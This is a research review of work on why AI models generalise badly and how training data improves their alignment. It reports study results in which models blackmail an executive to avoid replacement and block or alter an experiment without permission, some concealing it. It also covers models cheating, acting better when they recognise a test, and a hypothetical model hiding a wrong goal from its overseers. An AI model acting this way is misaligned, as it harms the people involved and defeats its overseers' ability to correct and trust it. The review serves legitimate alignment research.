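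The training levels had varied layouts, and Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent needs this variety to become skilled at all. But the coin was always at the right-hand end. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often in the test, and higher percentages helped more. Shah and colleagues placed coins randomly within only the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent still learned to fetch coins from anywhere.

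CoinRun therefore supports using varied data, but only when the variety is in the feature that will change in the test. A small amount of data targeting that feature worked where 100,000 different layouts had not. The researchers could choose that data because they knew which feature would change.

Other tasks need more varied training data. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network or the training algorithm.

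Armstrong and colleagues corrected the CoinRun agent with a specialised method that used no reward information from levels with moved coins. Their algorithm compared the original training data with images from 50 of these levels and produced two guesses about the goal. A person chose the right one, and the agent trained further on the new kind of level, using that guess as its reward. It got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 65.4% when it pursued both guesses without human help. This shows that one human choice can replace many labelled examples. But the method needed access to the test conditions, and the only evidence comes from a company testing its own proprietary algorithm on one game.

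### Finding the informative levels automatically

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way of finding the useful training levels without knowing in advance which feature matters. It relies on *regret*, the difference between the best reward that any agent could expect on a level and the reward that the current agent can expect:

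$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $V$ is the expected reward.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all levels. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so it may well stop at such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the optimum.

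*Minimax regret* training minimises the agent's regret on the levels where it is highest. An adversary, another part of the training program, looks for those levels. If the agent always runs to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese, the adversary selects levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels. The result assumes that the agent can see the whole level and that the adversary can choose any level.

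The approach resembles group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, but it doesn't need predefined groups. Regret is a better guide than low reward, because a level that no agent could solve gives a low reward but no regret.

The experiments used three maze games. With ordinary training on a random mixture of levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share of levels that distinguished the goals reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer of these levels. In the game where the cheese is normally in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced version, which could edit levels as well as select them and used the exact regret, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

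Developers will rarely know the exact regret, because calculating it requires knowing the best achievable reward. When the same method had to estimate that reward from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. The agent seldom earned a high reward by chance on the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated its regret there. If the initial mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

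Minimax regret is a specialised method because it changes the training procedure, but it works entirely by changing which data the agent trains on. Its success supports the view that agents need the right training situations and that ordinary training on a broad mixture may not make good enough use of them.

### From image benchmarks to aligned behaviour

One can combine the image results with CoinRun into an argument that broad data is also the best route to *aligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues what its developers intend. The argument has three premises:

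1. On image benchmarks, broader data improved OOD performance more than specialised methods did.
2. Failures of alignment are failures of OOD generalisation.
3. Developers can include the situations that matter in training.

The premise about image benchmarks is true of the comparison between CLIP and earlier robustness methods. It is less true of fine-tuning, where the choice of method made a large difference. Much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings came from drawings in its training data.

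CoinRun shows that an alignment failure can be a failure of OOD generalisation. The reward was correct on every training level, and the agent pursued the wrong goal only when conditions changed. Because the researchers designed the game to produce such a failure, the result does not show how common these failures are, or that all alignment failures are of this kind. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which the training feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. Training on more varied situations would not correct specification gaming if the feedback stayed the same.

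It can be hard to tell which problem a real system has. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. In that case, more varied requests would help. But OpenAI had also told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the raters would need different instructions.

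The wrong kind of variety in training data could also do harm. In CoinRun, varied layouts made the agent better at reaching the end of the level without teaching it to pursue the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do a lot of harm in a new situation where an incompetent one may do little.

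Developers can easily supply the right situations in CoinRun, because the coin is easy to move and everyone agrees that the agent should fetch it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both that developers can train the agent in situations that distinguish the goals and that they have a reliable reward for it there. The first condition is harder to meet when those situations are rare, because a random mixture may contain too few of them to affect training. Developers who know what to look for can add more, as they can in CoinRun by moving the coin.

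High-stakes situations are harder to train on. Developers cannot let an AI system cause a real disaster to see how it behaves, so alignment training for production models has to use written or simulated versions. Developers may also disagree about the right response, or reward the wrong one. Varied data might not distinguish the right goal from a wrong one at all if a model could recognise that it was in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that has the wrong goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. In training, it would act exactly like a model with the right goal.

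Developers do not know what training data to add for situations they have not foreseen. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, when the user always met friends in restaurants. The assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to follow the user's preferences, and nobody would have noticed until the pandemic began. Many other features of the world stay fixed during training, and developers cannot vary them all.

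Developers may not have to train a model on every situation it will face. The CoinRun agent learned to fetch coins from parts of the level where it had never seen one, and Goddard and colleagues' transformers handled tasks far outside their training range. But in both cases the researchers knew which feature would change and could measure how much it varied in the training data. Goddard and colleagues note that it is less clear how to measure the similarity of tasks in more general settings. Without such a measure, developers can't check in the same way whether an assistant's training is varied enough.

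## Training Claude on reasons, principles and varied settings

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic found that the safety training of its language model, Claude, was too narrow. Nearly all of it consisted of chats with a user, while developers were increasingly using language models as *agents*, which work on their own and act through tools such as an email account. Anthropic's researchers tried to fix this with several kinds of training data, and compared some of them on the same model.

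### The agentic misalignment evaluation

Anthropic published a test of *agentic misalignment* in 2025. In the main scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that an executive named Kyle will replace the model that afternoon with one that has different goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to do anything harmful, but it can send emails without approval, so it could threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the replacement.

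Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. None of the 16 models in the study blackmailed him when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 37% of runs when explicitly forbidden to use personal affairs as leverage.

These figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in real use, because the researchers kept revising the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave and wrote the emails to suggest that only blackmail would work. In the emails, Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the chief executive could not be reached. The evaluation is still a useful test of generalisation, because models that normally refuse harmful requests in chats acted harmfully in a setting unlike those chats. Later versions also test whether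 a model will sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

### Why good behaviour in chats did not carry over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, now think Claude behaved this way largely because its safety training did not cover situations like these, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. On their account, Claude treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continues it the way such stories usually go. They also considered two other explanations, that safety training had accidentally rewarded such misconduct and that training for other skills had encouraged it.

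Two of their results fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had linked good behaviour mainly to a character called Claude. They also took a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and trained it on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about a well-behaved AI. Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other tests.

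Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter article on the same work, adds that a scaled-down version of the usual safety training slightly lowered the rate of misconduct before levelling off. If that training had rewarded misconduct, the rate should have risen.

This is good evidence that the safety training had a gap. It is weaker evidence that the misconduct came from fiction in the pretraining data, because stories about a well-behaved AI might reduce misconduct whatever its cause.

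### Examples of good conduct, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. They used Claude to generate the scenarios and responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) after they further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on this and other data.

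| Additional training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small drop in misconduct, from 22% to 15%, is surprising because the training data covered situations much like the test and every example showed the right conduct. Training the image models described earlier on the kind of data used in the test usually raised their accuracy a great deal.

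To get better training responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it generated them, then removed the instructions before training. In the best set of instructions, they told Claude to be transparent, work within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The new responses were more likely to discuss why misconduct would be wrong. In one response generated without the instructions, Claude wrote mostly about the business problem and rejected sabotage in a single sentence. In one generated with them, it listed its ethical obligations and planned to raise its objections openly.

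Training on the responses with more reasoning cut misconduct to about 3%. The researchers found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. But the instructions may also have improved the conduct in the responses, for example by making the model more open about its disagreements, so the comparison does not completely separate the effect of giving reasons from that of setting a better example.

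### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table, the "difficult advice" dataset, is the most relevant to OOD generalisation. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attackers have been exploiting the delay that approval causes. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests allowing immediate action only where it is easy to reverse.

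Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Claude took no actions as an agent in the advice data, so it could not have learned the right response to the tests by copying similar actions.

The quality of the answers was crucial. After Claude drafted an answer, another copy of Claude rewrote it to match more closely the relevant part of Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing the values and character the company wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

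The rewriting also makes it hard to compare the advice with the test-like scenarios. The researchers don't describe rewriting the test-like responses, so the advice may have worked better per token because its answers were better rather than because its situations were further from the test. Advice without the rewriting did worse than the test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning, although its dataset was also much smaller.

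All these experiments varied what this report calls targeted data. The training method stayed the same, with the model learning to imitate example responses each time. The process for writing the advice data began with a description of the fault to correct, Claude's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests, so the data were not a broad sample of ordinary conversations. They looked very different from the test but addressed the same problem.

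Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour. It was a *held-out evaluation*, meaning that they had kept its scenarios and anything similar out of training. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like scenarios.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is better evidence. Both comparisons suggest that training on data similar to a test can make the test a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

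### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues next tried *synthetic document training*, which trains a model on machine-written texts resembling pretraining data before it learns to be an assistant. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution. The researchers also asked for some neutral or critical documents, as one would find on the web.

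Kutasov and colleagues also added fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. About 12,000 of these described the characters' thoughts as they coped with self-criticism or a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They do not know whether the psychological themes mattered or any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

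Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is not comparable with the 22% in the table because it covers only blackmail and comes from a different model, which had received only general chat training after pretraining. The remaining 19% is too high for documents alone to be a sufficient remedy, but the rate was still falling as the researchers increased the text to about 350 million tokens.

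These documents are targeted data, even though few readers would connect them with blackmail. Their formats also varied, and Kutasov and colleagues think this helped, but they did not test it separately from the content. They came closer to testing a method when they turned the same documents into question-and-answer chats. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats, although the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

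To test whether the improvements would last, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents. The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead. However, the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not work against the earlier training.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to follow a short constitution, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking its rules. The model learned the rewarded misconduct anyway, but some effects of the constitution training remained on other tasks. After learning to cheat on coding problems, the constitution-trained models exploited flawed scoring rules on written tasks about half as often as a model without the constitution training. These results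 do not contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, who had said they did not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat when training rewarded it.

### Unused tools and varied instructions

Kutasov and colleagues' experiment on reinforcement learning environments is the clearest test of breadth. The original environments covered many topics, but nearly all consisted of a harmful request with little or no *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation). The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for answering those requests.

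Adding environments with tools and detailed instructions to the training led to a small but significant increase in how fast the model improved on the misconduct tests. The requests were the same, so the gain must have come from the settings. Some of it may still reflect coverage of the test conditions, because the tests also give the model tools and detailed instructions. The researchers added the tools and instructions together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

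### How documents can change what a model learns from examples

In the experiments on Claude, better training data mostly meant better examples or more documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that documents can also change what a model learns from the same examples. A *Model Spec* is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave, much like Claude's constitution. In their method, a pretrained model trains on synthetic documents about its spec, then on example conversations.

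The researchers demonstrated this with preferences about cheese. They wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. One recommended them because they were affordable, and the other because of their link to American culture. The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

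The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second became more favourable to America on economic and cultural questions. Neither set of topics appeared in the cheese conversations. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations also contributed.

The cheese conversations fit two values equally well, just as CoinRun's original levels fit two goals. Langosco and colleagues resolved the ambiguity in CoinRun by moving some of the coins. Li and colleagues instead trained first on documents that explained the examples, and added no examples that distinguished the two values. The later training was identical, so the difference between the models must come from the documents, which are targeted data.

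Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their spec discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of single exchanges with a user, but in the tests the model had to use tools and find out for itself that the company might replace it.

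| Average misconduct (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5, but fine-tuning alone removed most of Qwen3's misconduct. With enough fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3's misconduct fell close to zero with or without the documents. The documents' main benefit for Qwen3 may therefore have been to reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 10, though a harder test might still show a difference in misconduct. The spec also addressed the motives that the tests are designed to provoke, so this is a weaker test of general principles than it might seem.

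### Do reasons work better than rules?

Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into more detailed rules and was as long as the second. Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the short one.

Explanations did better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, the failure rate was 20% with the short spec, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The experiment supports adding explanations, but it also shows that specifying more rules can improve generalisation.

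Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between models trained on constitutions with and without reasons. But the reasons all concerned American interests. The constitution told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depended on the world trusting American systems. A model might learn less from this than from an explanation of why harm is wrong. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Their training did not reduce agentic misalignment, and two of the three constitutions slightly increased it.

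### Tests outside Anthropic

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or its research programmes. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers partly replicated it by adapting the methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations that demonstrated good traits improved results on all four of their OOD tests, including agentic misalignment. Training on documents helped on most of them, but the team spent weeks getting the documents to work, and early versions often damaged the model's other abilities.

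The early Gemini models could also describe the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. One set of examples was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example was reasonable, but the data included none in which the model should simply answer, and it learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can undo the effect of training on documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later gave different answers,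 the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. A few examples that distinguish between two goals can therefore have a large effect, as they did in CoinRun. This helps a developer who knows which examples to add, but a small amount of bad data could also undo the benefit of a much larger set of documents.

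Documents also gave only limited help with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. Training on the charter raised the same type of model's rate of following two such rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of those rules in the documents with general descriptions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports still less encouraging results, with similar scores on realistic tests whether the training documents were about aligned or misaligned AI.

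Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and could not reproduce Anthropic's full training process, so their results are stronger evidence that document training can fail than that it does fail in Claude.

### Tests that a model may recognise

According to Anthropic, by May 2026 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Models could still misbehave in other scenarios, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new ones in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment because of its effects on an AI model's welfare, but the team has decided to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11.

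Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario to make particular models fail, so these counts can't be used to rank the models. The counts do suggest that many models took the ethical concern seriously enough to act on it. If so, teaching a model to reason about ethics does not by itself teach it when to leave a decision to humans.

A perfect score is also less reassuring if the model can recognise the test, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to show a model the record of a task it has completed and ask whether the record came from an evaluation.

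In Anthropic's 2025 study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real before acting. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test and 55.1% of those where it concluded that the situation was real. The model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour, so this does not prove that recognising the test made it behave better.

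Recognising a simulation can bias test results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes a model that realises its surroundings are simulated from one that realises researchers are testing its alignment. A model that thinks nobody can be hurt may misbehave more than it would in real use, while one that knows its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. A model can also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a Claude model argued that real computer systems were simulated and kept attacking them.

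Broader alignment training could make this problem worse. Based on the CoinRun results, developers could add scenarios about the most important decisions, such as whether to evade human control, and vary the settings and details. But invented high-stakes scenarios often look artificial, so a model could learn to behave well only in situations that look like tests, and would then pass any test it recognised.

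Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more in situations far from its training, which is consistent with this worry. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned how to behave in one kind of scenario and little else. Blackmail rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Advice data may carry less of this risk, because people do ask chatbots for advice and the conversations need not look like tests. Kutasov and colleagues also had Claude revise the questions to sound more like ones real users would ask. But a model can still learn an unwanted distinction from ordinary-looking data. For example, training it to be honest might teach it to be honest only when someone could check the answer. More varied examples would help if they included cases where nobody could check, but the developer would still need a way to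 reward honesty there.

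## Documents about well-behaved AI and reinforcement of good traits: results that disagree

Anthropic's documents about its constitution changed how Claude behaved in situations that the documents did not describe. Three other studies from 2026 tested whether a modest amount of training data could broadly improve a model's conduct. Two used the same documents about AI but reached different conclusions about how far the effect extended. In the third, OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly and found improvements on most of its tests, including many that did not resemble the training data.

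### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

Web text contains a lot of science fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and a model trained on it may behave the same way. Tests of this idea, known as *self-fulfilling misalignment*, usually start from a model already trained on such text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text.

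One study compared four training sets. The first was ordinary web text, and the second was the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were ordinary web text plus about 1% machine-written documents, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations in one set and badly in the other. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

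The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of training documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks on AI safety.

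They then gave every model the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Misaligned choices (%) | Matching documents, before post-training | No matching documents, before | Matching documents, after post-training | No matching documents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
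| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, which post-training reduced but did not remove. They helped about as much on questions without matching documents as on questions with them. This is only a mild distribution shift, however, because Claude wrote both sets of questions, which covered similar risks in the same two-choice format.

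The 45% score for the model trained on ordinary web text is hard to interpret because random guessing would score 50%. That model also favoured the first option more strongly than the other models did, so its score may partly reflect confusion rather than a tendency to misbehave. Guessing cannot explain the 9% score. But OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that had not trained on the documents about well-behaved AI, scored 15% after its own post-training, so there are other ways to reach a similar level.

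The documents did not have to be present throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues also tried adding 500 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, less than a tenth of the original amount, at the very end. That model chose the misaligned action 1% of the time before post-training and 15% after it.

The timing of the documents about misaligned AI had a stranger effect. A model trained on them throughout pretraining did better after post-training than one trained on ordinary web text, but a model trained on them only at the end did worse, making misaligned choices 46% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they have no full explanation.

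Fiction did not work as well as the other documents. The researchers tried 880 million tokens of out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and report negative results. They suggest that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and that the other documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test questions. In Anthropic's experiments, however, stories about well-behaved AI characters reduced misconduct.

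### OpenAI's test of the same documents

Two-choice questions are very different from the work that AI agents do, so OpenAI tried Tice and colleagues' documents on a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, roughly 340 million tokens. A second trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, on mathematics, coding and other questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

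On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the model trained on documents about aligned AI doing best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI doing worst. All three scored much higher than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller.

The order did not hold on seven chat tests, which included a blackmail scenario and real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception. The two kinds of document gave similar results on five of the seven. Documents about aligned AI did better on the blackmail scenario, but documents about misaligned AI did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law. On every chat test, using either kind did at least as well as using no documents.

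The documents made no significant difference on average in agentic tests of whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks it could not complete honestly. The model trained on documents about aligned AI did best on two of these tests and worst on another.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, which would explain why both kinds helped in chat. The documents might also have made the model better at recognising tests. The researchers did not measure this, so even the improvements in chat may not reflect better conduct.

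### Why the document studies differ

The documents affected answers to the two-choice questions in both studies, so the results agree where the studies overlap. Tice and colleagues could not have seen the effect fade on agentic tasks, because their models were too weak to attempt them. The simplest explanation of the difference is therefore that the models learned something fairly specific to the situations the documents described, much as CLIP's accuracy on drawings depended on drawings in its training data.

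The later training also differed. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and Baines and colleagues found that it can weaken the effect of documents. In their invented world of trading voyages, documents about the charter made the model follow it 34% more often when later training used example answers, but only 8% more often when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When they allowed written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

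Reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the effects of Anthropic's documents survived it. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. The documents may need later training that draws out the conduct they describe. Baines and colleagues similarly think that documents work best alongside later training that covers everything the developer wants. They also invented a programming language and trained models on documents about its rules, then on examples that used only half of those rules. The models came to use the other rules less during the second stage.

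Quantity probably does not explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's results differ, because Anthropic's largest document set was about the same size. The documents differed more in content, since Tice and colleagues' described choices by many fictional AI systems, whereas Anthropic's explained the values of Claude by name. A model may be more likely to act on a description of itself than on stories about other AIs. None of these studies trained the same model on both sets of documents, so they cannot separate the effect of the content from that of later training.

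### Emergent misalignment: narrow bad data with broad effects

Training on examples of bad conduct can affect a model's behaviour much more broadly than developers expect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. It praised Nazi ideology, gave harmful advice and said AIs should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

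Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when they trained on secure code, or when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The teaching examples contained the same insecure code as the original ones, so the researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. The model seems to have learned from the original examples that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users.

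Here too, more than one rule fits the training data, since "write insecure code" and "be malicious" would both produce the examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work which found that different narrow datasets lead models to a shared internal representation of general misalignment. That work argues that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss on the training data. On this account, the model has already learned what a malicious character is like in pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to select that character.

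Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf compared the model's internal activity on identical text under prompts describing the speaker as reckless or careful. The difference was similar in four unrelated subjects. Removing this difference from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not separate the broad effect from the narrow one.

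This broad misalignment varied across questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues' 20% misalignment rate came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a set of 48. Misalignment was also stronger when the format of the questions resembled the training data, such as when they asked for an answer in code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

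*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which misalignment rates changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. In Nadaf's own runs, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the model trained on the teaching version. This is the reverse of the order Betley and colleagues found. The intention behind the examples may therefore matter less in some models than the original experiment suggests.

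### Rewarding good traits

Narrow good data might select a good character if narrow bad data can select a bad one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in an OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated conversations that tested them in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would mean changing the robots' software while most of them are working. In a good answer, the model looks for a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few charging robots and plans how to reverse it.

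Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the model earned reward for meeting them. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard mixture.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The topics tested included deception, medical advice, cheating on coding tasks and harmful actions by agents.

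Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. That model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Varied conversations across twelve domains were not enough alone. The gains came from what the researchers rewarded, so the method is closer to targeted data than to general breadth.

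The trait-trained model may have improved partly by refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions that both had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Refusals therefore explain at most some of the improvement, although the increase in everyday refusals is a drawback.

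The model may also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real ChatGPT use, which should be harder to identify as a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This is good evidence that the model improved somewhat in ordinary use, though probably by less than the overall average of 9.1 points.

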